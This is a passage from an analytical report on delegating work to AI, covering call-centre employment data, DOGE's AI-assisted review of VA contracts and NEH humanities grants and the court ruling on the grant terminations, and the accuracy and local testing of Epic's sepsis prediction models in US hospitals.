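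The 5.3% is a net figure, so it already accounts for any call centre workers whom companies rehired. If most cuts had been mistakes that employers quickly reversed, headcount ought to have recovered by now. Klarna partly returned customer service work to people, so a lasting fall in that kind of work is useful evidence to set against Klarna's experience.

The timing fits the spread of chatbots but doesn't prove that they caused the change. Comparing call centres with other office work makes the link more plausible. In middle-income countries, employment in both used to rise together, but after ChatGPT appeared, call centre employment stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. Cheaper phone plans and better websites may also reduce calls, but it would be a coincidence if their effect had begun then.

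Economists disagree about whether AI will keep shrinking this industry. Emma Harrington of the University of Virginia told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across countries more easily when software handles the language barrier, which could bring more work to offshore call centres. Others expect the jobs to last because AI still isn't good enough.

Payroll records point to job losses that surveys of rehiring would miss, because an employer that simply stops recruiting graduates has no laid-off workers to rehire. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. After allowing for shocks to individual firms, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI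 does the work rather than helping people do it. Employment among experienced workers in exposed occupations held steady.

That pattern may also recreate Ford's problem more slowly. Employers are keeping the people who can judge AI's work now, but people usually need years in junior jobs to become veterans. A firm that hires few juniors today may have few experienced people to check its systems in 2040, unless AI needs much less checking by then.

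None of these data show that the AI does the work well. A company can cut its call centre, save money and never learn that customers are giving up. If an employer keeps using AI in place of workers, that is evidence that the employer is satisfied, but a buyer's satisfaction is weak evidence of quality for a credence good.

### Which decisions become news

Even accurate case studies can badly mislead readers about how often delegation fails. Suppose 1,000 companies delegate a job to AI and 900 succeed. If journalists report one in five failures but only one in a hundred successes, they will write about 20 failures and nine successes. Someone who judges by those 29 stories will think AI delegation fails about 70% of the time, when the true rate is 10%.

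Companies have reasons to hide failures too. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that shareholders may have welcomed the cuts, which makes it embarrassing for a company to admit that it wasn't ready for them. So the press misses many failures as well as many successes, and nobody knows which it misses more often. Ford discussed its mistake when it was about to top a quality ranking, and the mistake made its recovery more impressive. A carmaker that had made the same mistake and was still near the bottom would have had little reason to discuss it publicly.

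Many successful decisions also involve no job cuts. According to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect*, only 20% of the 321 customer service leaders Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced headcount while adopting AI. Counts of reversed layoffs leave out the other 80%, whether or not AI was helping them. Fortune (2026) reported a separate Gartner study, which found that companies with high returns from AI had cut staff at nearly the same rate as companies with low or negative returns. Whether a company has cut staff is therefore a poor guide to whether its AI works.

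To estimate how often delegation fails, researchers would need to select organisations when those organisations decide to delegate, before anyone knows the results, and then measure the quality of the work for several years. At Ford, that would have meant starting before 2023 and following the cars well past their first 90 days.

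## US government reviews of veterans' contracts and humanities grants

Companies such as Ford seldom publish what they asked an AI system to do or what it answered. Two reviews that the US government ran in 2025 are much better documented. The engineer on one published his code, and a lawsuit brought out spreadsheets and sworn testimony about the other.

Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) ran the AI part of both reviews. President Trump had created DOGE that January to cut federal spending, and an executive order in February gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. DOGE used AI for much of the work of judging which contracts and grants met the criteria for cutting.

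### A contract tool written on the second day

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and its purchases range from blood tests to internet connections. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with nearly 15 years' experience, started work there for DOGE on 17 March. He had no background in health care or government, according to ProPublica, a news organisation that obtained his code and the contracts it flagged. By the end of his second day he had used AI to help write a first version of a tool for finding contracts to cancel.

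Lavingia said that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days. The VA puts the number of contracts at 76,000. Reviewing those at an hour each would take 475 people a month. The VA has nearly 500,000 employees, but it would have had to pull hundreds of specialists off other work, so using AI for a first sort was a reasonable idea.

The tool ran each contract through an OpenAI model twice, each time giving it only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which in these contracts contain little more than summary information. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI models can take in more than 50 times as much. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for. That does not fully explain the cut-off, since a program can feed a long document to a model in sections.

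In the first pass, the model extracted facts such as the contract number and total value, although accurate figures were already available in USASpending, a public database. The model sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page or read an outdated version of the contract. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same figure more than a thousand times, which would look odd even to someone who knew nothing about hospitals. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the values.

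In the second pass, the model decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. His basic rule was that any contract not "directly supporting patient care" was munchable. The prompt gave some examples of direct care and of work that staff could take over, but left out much of what a person would need to apply the rules.

| What the prompt told the model to consider | What the model didn't know | What happened |
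|---|---|---|
| Whether the contract directly supported patient care | How much of the support behind doctors and nurses counted | It flagged internet service for VA offices |
| Whether VA staff could do the work instead | Whether the VA had people free to do it | It flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason, during a hiring freeze |
| Whether the contract involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) | What counted as DEI | It flagged very few, probably because the opening pages rarely mention the subject |
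| Whether the price was reasonable | What similar contracts cost | It had to guess |

The internet contracts show how much depended on the undefined word "directly". According to the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, the prompt opened with an instruction to spare healthcare IT "directly supporting patient care". The model classed an internet connection as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and flagged it. A nurse who looks up a patient's allergies online might well call the connection direct support.

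Another contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model filled in every field as "not found", then labelled the contract "munchable" because it had no evidence that the work was essential. A more careful design would have let the model answer "cannot tell" and pass the contract to a person.

Lavingia's revisions made this worse. He thought one passage of the prompt probably came after a DOGE colleague complained that the tool was "not being aggressive enough". ProPublica found that every clarification based on past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. If colleagues complain only when a list is too short, each revision will make the list longer, whether or not the result is more accurate.

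### What the VA did with the list

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia told ProPublica that he gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that nobody ended a contract without human review. He admitted that the tool made mistakes and said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, called the review a "commonsense precedent". He said that VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times, and that the department would not cancel services to veterans without a contingency plan. If staff did review every decision this way, the tool only did the initial sorting, and its errors mostly wasted reviewers' time.

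It is hard to tell how thorough those reviews were. Staff said that earlier in the year they sometimes had little time to defend a contract, and one recalled getting a few hours. An internal email limited them to one sentence of 255 characters. The Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, however, quotes a VA statement of 3 March that subject experts could stop a cancellation they thought would harm veterans. Both the email and the statement date from before Lavingia arrived, so neither shows how people handled his list. Many VA employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

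By June 2025 the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica matched at least two dozen of them to the tool's list, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research and one for blood analysis by Columbia University. Two dozen out of the 2,000 flagged suggests that reviewers didn't cancel everything the tool flagged. The true overlap could be much larger, though, because ProPublica reported that two senators had complained that the VA's list of cancelled contracts was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies". The overlap also doesn't prove that any particular cancellation was wrong, since a tool can flag a contract for a silly reason when the contract is also poor value.

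### One question about 'DEI'

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. In early April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026 Judge McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, which describes in detail how DOGE chose the grants.

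NEH staff had already rated every grant awarded since January 2021 as low, medium, high or "not applicable" for its connection with DEI and other subjects that Trump's executive orders had targeted. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, administered grants or assessed humanities projects before joining the administration.

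Fox wanted to find more grants to cut among those that staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain the answer in under 120 characters. Fox testified that he never defined DEI for ChatGPT and wasn't sure how it understood the term. Cavanaugh testified that they didn't read the grant applications, only the descriptions, the amounts and whether any money was left to pay.

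| What the grant paid for | ChatGPT's reason for connecting it with DEI |
|---|---|
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Digitising old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
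| A whaling museum's display of a full-size whale skeleton | It would create "an inclusive and impactful experience" |

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have supplied reasons to cut grants because the repeated requests implied that Fox wanted them. That is possible, but ChatGPT sometimes answered "No". For example, it cleared a reading programme for veterans in West Texas, though it flagged a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans.

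The wording of the question may explain more. Fox asked whether grants related to DEI "at all", and a museum display that describes itself as inclusive does relate to inclusion, if only slightly. Trump's order told agencies to identify grantees who had received money to provide or advance DEI programmes, services or activities. Fox's question was much broader, so some of ChatGPT's answers to it may have been defensible.

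### How much ChatGPT decided

DOGE marked about 1,477 grants, or roughly 97%, for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. It labelled 1,057 grants as DEI and listed about 400 others without that label. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, so a "Yes" ruled a grant out, but most grants with a "No" were also marked for cancellation.

For many grants, ChatGPT probably supplied a reason for a decision that DOGE would have made anyway. Michael McDonald, then the NEH's acting chairman, testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate". In most of the experiments on automation bias, by contrast, people wanted the right answer and trusted the machine too much. A more accurate model might have produced better explanations for the NEH cuts without saving many grants.

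McDonald, the official with legal authority over the grants, testified that nobody told him about ChatGPT. On 1 April he emailed Fox that projects should keep their funding if the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added that the decision was DOGE's. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote and sent the termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

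Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", which implies that somebody reviewed them afterwards, but McMahon found no evidence of any meaningful review. Neither Fox nor the government could point to a single grant whose funding Fox had kept after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it. It is hard to believe that the answers were good enough to need no reversals, given that the list included the whale skeleton.

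The grantees could not challenge these rationales because the letters they received didn't include them, and instead cited changed priorities and the president's agenda. After grantees and scholarly associations sued, the government's first official record of the decision consisted of 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. The court ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more. When the plaintiffs asked for judgment in March 2026, they could rely on these records and on depositions (American Historical Association, *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit*, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers exposed the faulty rationales many months after the cuts.

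Lavingia's code became public sooner, because he posted a version online in late March 2025. He said Elon Musk had approved this. Outside experts could soon examine the code line by line. DOGE dismissed Lavingia after he gave a magazine interview about his work.

### Who answers for ChatGPT's output

The government argued, in McMahon's summary, that there was no real constitutional problem because ChatGPT had done any classifying by viewpoint. In the passage McMahon quotes from its brief, the government made the milder claim that Fox only used ChatGPT to bring out relevant context and to "inform DEI rationale".

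McMahon rejected the argument in either form. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so for constitutional purposes the classifications were the government's own. The judge compared the government with lawyers who file briefs citing court cases that an AI system invented. Courts punish those lawyers even if they blame the software.

This part of the ruling matters well beyond grants, because an agency that could disown an AI system's output could get around a legal limit by having software make the forbidden distinction. Fox's uncertainty about how ChatGPT interpreted "DEI" was no defence, which implies that officials can be answerable for a system's interpretation of a word even if they don't know what that interpretation is.

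But the holding on AI only removed an excuse. McMahon decided the case on three other grounds:

- The terminations violated the First Amendment, because the government withdrew money over the views it thought the projects expressed and over their association with the Biden administration.
- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to pick grants.
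- DOGE had no authority from Congress to terminate NEH grants at all.

None of these grounds depends on AI. McMahon's reasoning would still have applied if Fox had read every application and written every rationale himself, with perfect accuracy. The judge says the DEI label had the same effect on a grant whether or not it was correct.

The plaintiffs had also claimed that the terminations were "arbitrary and capricious", the usual legal test for an agency decision made without proper reasons. Of their claims, this was the closest to the question of whether an agency may rely on unchecked AI answers. McMahon left it undecided because two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had cast doubt on whether a district court could hear it, and because the plaintiffs would have gained nothing more by winning it. The ruling is therefore weak support for the argument that using ChatGPT carelessly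 is unlawful in itself.

The government also argued that a dispute over grant money belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the United States. McMahon answered that the plaintiffs were asserting constitutional rights, not asking for payment. The government also said that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified to that, but his own emails contradicted him.

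The government also argued that it doesn't have to subsidise every kind of speech, and that an elected administration may change priorities, reward merit and cut waste. McMahon accepted that a new administration can set its own lawful priorities for future grants. But Congress had specifically told the NEH to support work on minority and tribal communities, and DOGE had not assessed the grants' merit.

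McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. If an appeals court overturns the ruling, it seems most likely to do so on jurisdiction. The Supreme Court split on a similar question in one of the 2025 orders, and Justice Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, thought the district court probably couldn't hear challenges to the grant terminations themselves. A reversal on jurisdiction would not address the reasoning about AI output, but that reasoning would then carry much less legal weight.

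### Criteria that nobody can check

Lavingia had a fair amount of tool knowledge but almost no domain expertise. He had no formal training in AI, but he expected his tool to make mistakes and warned people not to obey it. Fox seems to have had little of either. Giving both men an expert adviser would not have solved the whole problem, because some of their questions had no settled answer.

A clerk with access to USASpending can look up a contract's value, but checking whether a contract is "munchable" requires a definition that nobody had supplied. A senior nurse could explain exactly what a hospital uses its internet connection for and still be unable to say whether the model was wrong to flag it, because nobody had decided what counted as "direct" support. Domain experts can use their knowledge to check the model's output only once somebody has told them what to look for.

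Suppose two specialists separately sort the same 100 contracts into munchable and not munchable, and agree on only 60. On the other 40, any answer the model gives will match one specialist and contradict the other. Even a perfect model would therefore agree with them at most 60 + 20 = 80% of the time on average. A manager who sees a score of 70% can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the model's errors and how much from the vague instruction.

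The VA could have asked more definite questions, such as whether any hospital would have to delay or cancel a treatment within 30 days if the contract ended, and whether the VA already employed people with time to do the work. Specialists would still disagree about some contracts, but over facts they could look into. For the humanities grants, Fox could have kept to the executive order and asked whether a grant paid for a DEI programme, such as staff training. The whale skeleton would clearly have passed. People could check answers based on a definition like that, though it wouldn't make the criterion lawful.

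People work with vague terms all the time. Laws require "reasonable" care without defining it, and an experienced contracts officer can usually tell which services are essential. A vague instruction is much safer when it goes to somebody with the background to fill in what it leaves out. The officer knows how the hospital works, can explain a decision when a colleague challenges it, and will probably decide the next similar case in the same way. Lavingia's model had only the first few pages of a contract, and ChatGPT had a short description and 120 characters.

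### What fifty cases would have shown

Before anyone acted on the VA list, Lavingia could have picked 50 flagged contracts at random and asked the staff who relied on those contracts to check the tool's answers. At 20 minutes per contract, five people could have done the roughly 17 hours of work in half a day. The 1,100 contracts listed at $34 million each were probably among the 2,000 or so that the tool flagged. If so, about half the sample would have had a wildly wrong value.

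The sample would also have caught less obvious errors if they were common. If one flagged contract in ten was as important as the ceiling lifts, a sample of 50 would have had about a 0.5% chance of including none of them. If only one in a hundred was, that chance would have been about 60%. A sample this small can therefore show that a tool isn't fit to use, but not that every contract on the list is safe to cancel. Adding some contracts the tool had not flagged would have shown whether it was missing savings, which the administration had reason to want to know.

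Within the first few contracts, staff would probably have asked what "direct" meant. That question alone would have justified the exercise, because Lavingia could have fixed the wording before running the tool on the other contracts.

At the NEH, DOGE already had most of what it needed for such a test. Subject staff had marked the grants "not applicable", so every "Yes" from ChatGPT contradicted people who knew the work. DOGE treated these as grants that the staff had missed. It had some reason to, since staff might protect projects they had helped to fund, and Cavanaugh said that DOGE worked fast to stop employees "dragging their feet". Reading 50 of the disputed descriptions beside ChatGPT's reasons would have helped to show whether the staff were hiding DEI projects or ChatGPT was applying the term too broadly.

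McDonald did something like this under oath. He had gone along with cutting DEI grants, so he had no obvious motive to defend the ones in dispute. When he was shown a handful of ChatGPT's rationales, he agreed that several failed to identify anything to do with DEI, and said that one "mischaracterizes the grant". The plaintiffs' lawyers presumably picked examples that suited them, so his answers don't show how often ChatGPT was wrong. But they do suggest that an hour spent checking the spreadsheet would have been enough to reveal a problem.

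DOGE might not have listened. McDonald raised much the same objection before most of the letters went out, and Fox and Cavanaugh overruled him. The VA had more reason to want the test, because it had publicly promised to protect patient care and its tool had flagged the maintenance of patient lifts.

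## Hospitals that bought a sepsis alarm

The DOGE employees who sorted contracts and grants knew little about the work they were judging. Hospitals employ many people who know medicine well, but hundreds of US hospitals still relied on an AI system to warn of sepsis, a deadly condition, before anyone had published a large independent test of the system.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs are vague, and doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis until later. Software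 that reliably spotted it a few hours sooner could save many lives.

### From patient records to a risk score

More than half of US hospitals keep their patients' records in software made by Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression, which is a much simpler kind of AI than a chatbot. It multiplies each relevant fact in a patient's record, such as age, pulse or a laboratory result, by a fixed weight, then adds up the products and converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 100. Epic built the model on data from about 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The software updates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

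The Fierce Healthcare article *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that by 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model. The model came with Epic's records software, so adopting it may have felt more like switching on a feature than buying a medical product.

### The test at Michigan

The University of Michigan's health system was one of those customers. It had asked Karandeep Singh, a doctor who studies health data, to chair a committee overseeing machine learning. He became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how well their tools worked, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues then compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital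 stays (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021) in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of patients without sepsis who are wrongly flagged, for every score a hospital could choose as its trigger. Epic's documents give an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

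An AUC doesn't show how many alerts staff will get or how many sepsis cases the model will miss, because both depend on the score that triggers an alert. Michigan had set that score at 6. At that setting, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and did not flag 83% of those without it (its specificity). For 1,000 hospital stays, those rates give the following numbers.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
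|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only about one alert in eight is correct. An alarm that picked 181 patients at random would have found about 13 of the sepsis cases, and the model finds 10 more than that. The lack of an alert gives little reassurance, because 5.7% of patients without one have sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 94% of patients without an alert are free of sepsis, although the figure for all patients is 93%.

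Staff also learned nothing new from many of the 23 correct alerts. In the full study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics within three hours of its onset, or about five for every 1,000 stays. The study reported these as 7% of all patients with sepsis, including those treated on time. The model missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, 40% of whom also got antibiotics late or not at all. It therefore flagged 21% of the roughly 870 patients whose antibiotics were late or never given.

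The alarm could still be worth having. If a nurse needs five minutes to check each alert, 181 alerts take about 15 hours, or three hours for each of the five patients whose treatment was running late. A hospital might gladly spend three hours of nurses' time for a chance to save a life. But that time is well spent only if nurses keep checking carefully when seven alerts in eight are false, and if the alert comes early enough to help.

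The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The university's first Covid patient had arrived a few weeks earlier, so the pandemic may have made the problem worse.

### Why doctors could not tell

Although hospitals had medical expertise, the alarm was close to a credence good for them. A nurse who answers an alert can examine the patient and judge whether it was right. When a patient develops sepsis without an alert, staff treat the patient and have no particular reason to look up the software's score. Nurses could notice the 158 false alerts, but nobody at the bedside would have counted the 47 missed cases. To find those, someone has to collect every sepsis case over several months and compare each one with the stored scores.

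Everyday experience could also have made the alarm seem better than it was. The model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so a doctor who suspected an infection and prescribed antibiotics could raise the patient's score. An alert that followed would look impressive but add nothing to what the doctor already suspected. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that when researchers there later used only data from before patients had tests or treatment, the model was no better than chance at identifying who would develop sepsis.

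This timing problem also helps to explain why Epic's figures were so much higher. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The 2021 study used a definition closer to Medicare's and discarded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. A hospital relying on Epic's figure of 0.76 or more could have expected far too much from the alarm, even if Epic had calculated the figure correctly.

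Secrecy only partly explains why hospitals could not judge the alarm's competence. The Michigan researchers criticised the spread of proprietary models whose performance documents no outsider had reviewed. Epic replied that its customers could see the full formula, the inputs and its accuracy measurements. That may well be true, but even an excellent doctor can't work out from a list of weights how many cases the model will miss on a particular ward.

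A hospital also could not safely rely on another hospital's test of the model. Published AUCs for the original model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*), which are the places where an early warning would be most useful.

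The remaining obstacle was a lack of staff who could evaluate such models. An editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to employ data scientists for this work. Unlike Michigan, most hospitals don't have a research university or a committee with a curious chairman.

### Epic's reply and a better model

Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said that Michigan's trigger was low, which would suit a team that wanted to flag more patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alerts. That is true, but a higher trigger would also catch fewer than the 33% of cases that Michigan's caught. Changing the trigger does not change the AUC. According to Dutta and colleagues, the original model's weights were fixed, so tuning could not have changed how it ranked patients either.

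Epic had a better argument in a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The Michigan researchers had measured the model's predictions rather than deaths, and a mediocre alarm might still sometimes prompt staff to check a patient who needs attention. But the South Carolina study compared patients before and after the alerts began, so other improvements in care could account for some of the difference.

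Epic released a revised model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it first. They ran the original model in the background on the same patients. The revised model did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

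To compare the sites fairly, Wong and colleagues set each one's trigger so that the revised model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
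| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's trigger of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. The AUC is also a poor guide to how many false alerts a buyer's staff will face. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a larger share of alerts are false there than at Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer among its patients.

The last column matters because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient's blood count isn't back yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, the revised model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases, not 60%. Counting them may be too strict, since no software can give much warning of an illness that is obvious on arrival. But a manager who wants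 to know how many septic patients the alarm will help needs the 42% figure.

Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, tested the revised model before deciding whether to use it. For more than five months in 2024, the software scored every patient and stored the results where clinicians couldn't see them. A silent test like this is a good way to validate a model locally, because no patient depends on the alarm and the alarm can't influence the doctors' decisions, which help to define the outcome.

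Dutta and colleagues then checked the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis, using 198,494 encounters. Under the definition common in research, 5,832 encounters involved sepsis and the AUC was 0.89. Under the one used for hospitals' quality reports, the figures were 2,366 and 0.94, and under the one public health agencies use to track the illness, they were 3,881 and 0.85. Someone could therefore make the model look better or worse by choosing a definition, without making up any numbers. Under the research definition, a trigger that caught 82% of cases required staff to assess about nine patients for each one who had sepsis.

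The revised model is clearly better than the one Michigan criticised in 2021, so a hospital that rejected Epic's alarm then and has not reassessed it may now be making the error of disuse. But Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 used the revised one for live predictions. Some of those still using the original may have good local results, since it reached an AUC of 0.84 at one of the four sites, but the revised model did better even there. Wong and colleagues' study was not designed to show whether the revised alarm reduces deaths.

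### How many hospitals run their own tests

The best evidence comes from an annual survey of US hospitals' technology. Paige Nong and colleagues published an analysis of the 2023 answers in Health Affairs in 2025. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, the survey covered 2,425 hospitals, and about 65% used predictive models. Healthcare Dive reports that only 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms for one group of patients.

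The share of hospitals that test their predictive AI for accuracy seems to be rising. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested most or all of their models for accuracy in 2024, up from 63% a year earlier. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but also counted hospitals whose models ran outside the records system, and put the 2024 figure at 66%. It also found that a third of hospitals did not test for accuracy, test for bias or monitor results after launch for most of their models.

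These figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. Only about half of those invited to the 2024 survey replied. It also asked whether anyone had evaluated the models using data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes because its parent company had tested a model in another city. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 82% of hospitals reported testing at least some models for accuracy, but another 15% said they didn't know. The survey goes to whoever knows most about the hospital's technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the sepsis alarm, the doctors who respond to it are unlikely to know either.

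No newer national figures on testing seem to be available, although hospitals have since adopted much more AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, mostly to write up notes from recordings of appointments, but they give no figures on local testing. A hospital can at least compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient, while a clinical note can go wrong in many more ways.

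Well-resourced hospitals test more. Nong and colleagues found that the hospitals most likely to test had high profit margins, belonged to larger groups or had built their own models. Chang and colleagues' 2024 figures show that some of the gaps are wide.

| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Of those, tested most or all models for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% |
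| Independent | 37% | 41% |
| Critical access (fewer than 25 beds, far from other hospitals) | 50% | 59% |
| All others | 80% | 74% |
| Uses the leading records software | 90% | 80% |
| Uses other records software | 50% | 52% |

The gap between independent hospitals and members of larger systems grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024, because system members advanced while independent hospitals made no progress.

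Independent hospitals test less, but far fewer of them use predictive AI at all. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all hospitals that use predictive AI without reporting tests of most of their models, which is about 22% of independent hospitals and 21% of those in systems. Careless use of AI is therefore not mainly a problem of poor hospitals. Independent hospitals are also the most likely to miss out on models that work. Some may have sensibly decided not to use what they can't test and others may lack the money, but the survey doesn't distinguish between them.

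### Guidance that hospitals may interpret flexibly

The Joint Commission sets standards for US hospitals and accredits many of them. In June 2025 it formed a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. The Joint Commission (2025) said the partners wanted good practice in AI to reach more than 80% of US healthcare organisations. On 17 September they issued joint guidance that lists seven elements of responsible AI use (Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025)).

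Under the guidance, health systems should ask vendors how they validated a product, whether the product can be validated locally and how they looked for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. Hospitals should then keep testing the product in use, with more effort where the risk is greater. They can build their own monitoring or contract it out, including to the company that supplies their records software.

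Asking the vendor is a reasonable start, but it would not have been enough with the original sepsis model. A hospital that asked Epic in 2019 would presumably have heard that the AUC was 0.76 to 0.83. It would also have needed to ask which patients counted as having sepsis, and whether the figure included scores calculated after a doctor had acted. Any experienced sepsis doctor could understand the answers, so a hospital with no data scientists could still use its doctors' expertise. Paying the records company to monitor its own model is riskier, because the company would again choose the definitions.

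The guidance is non-binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. CHAI says that hospitals may interpret "appropriate local validation" to suit their circumstances. This flexibility helps small hospitals, but it also makes it hard to say that any hospital has fallen short. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification for organisations that use AI responsibly, according to 24x7. Hospitals that already test their models will probably apply first.

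The national surveys can't yet show whether the guidance has changed anything, because the 2024 survey closed a year before the guidance appeared and the 2025 survey closed only a month after it.

Small hospitals also see too few sepsis cases to measure an alarm's performance precisely, a problem that neither guidance nor money can quickly solve. The two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham test together had 102 cases in five and a half months, by the research definition. A hospital that measured a sensitivity of 60% from about 50 cases could be confident only that the true figure was between about 47% and 73%. That is precise enough to detect an alarm that catches only a third of cases, as the original did at Michigan, but not to tell whether retraining has raised sensitivity from 55% to 65%.

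## Deloitte's report for the Australian government and the rules for buyers

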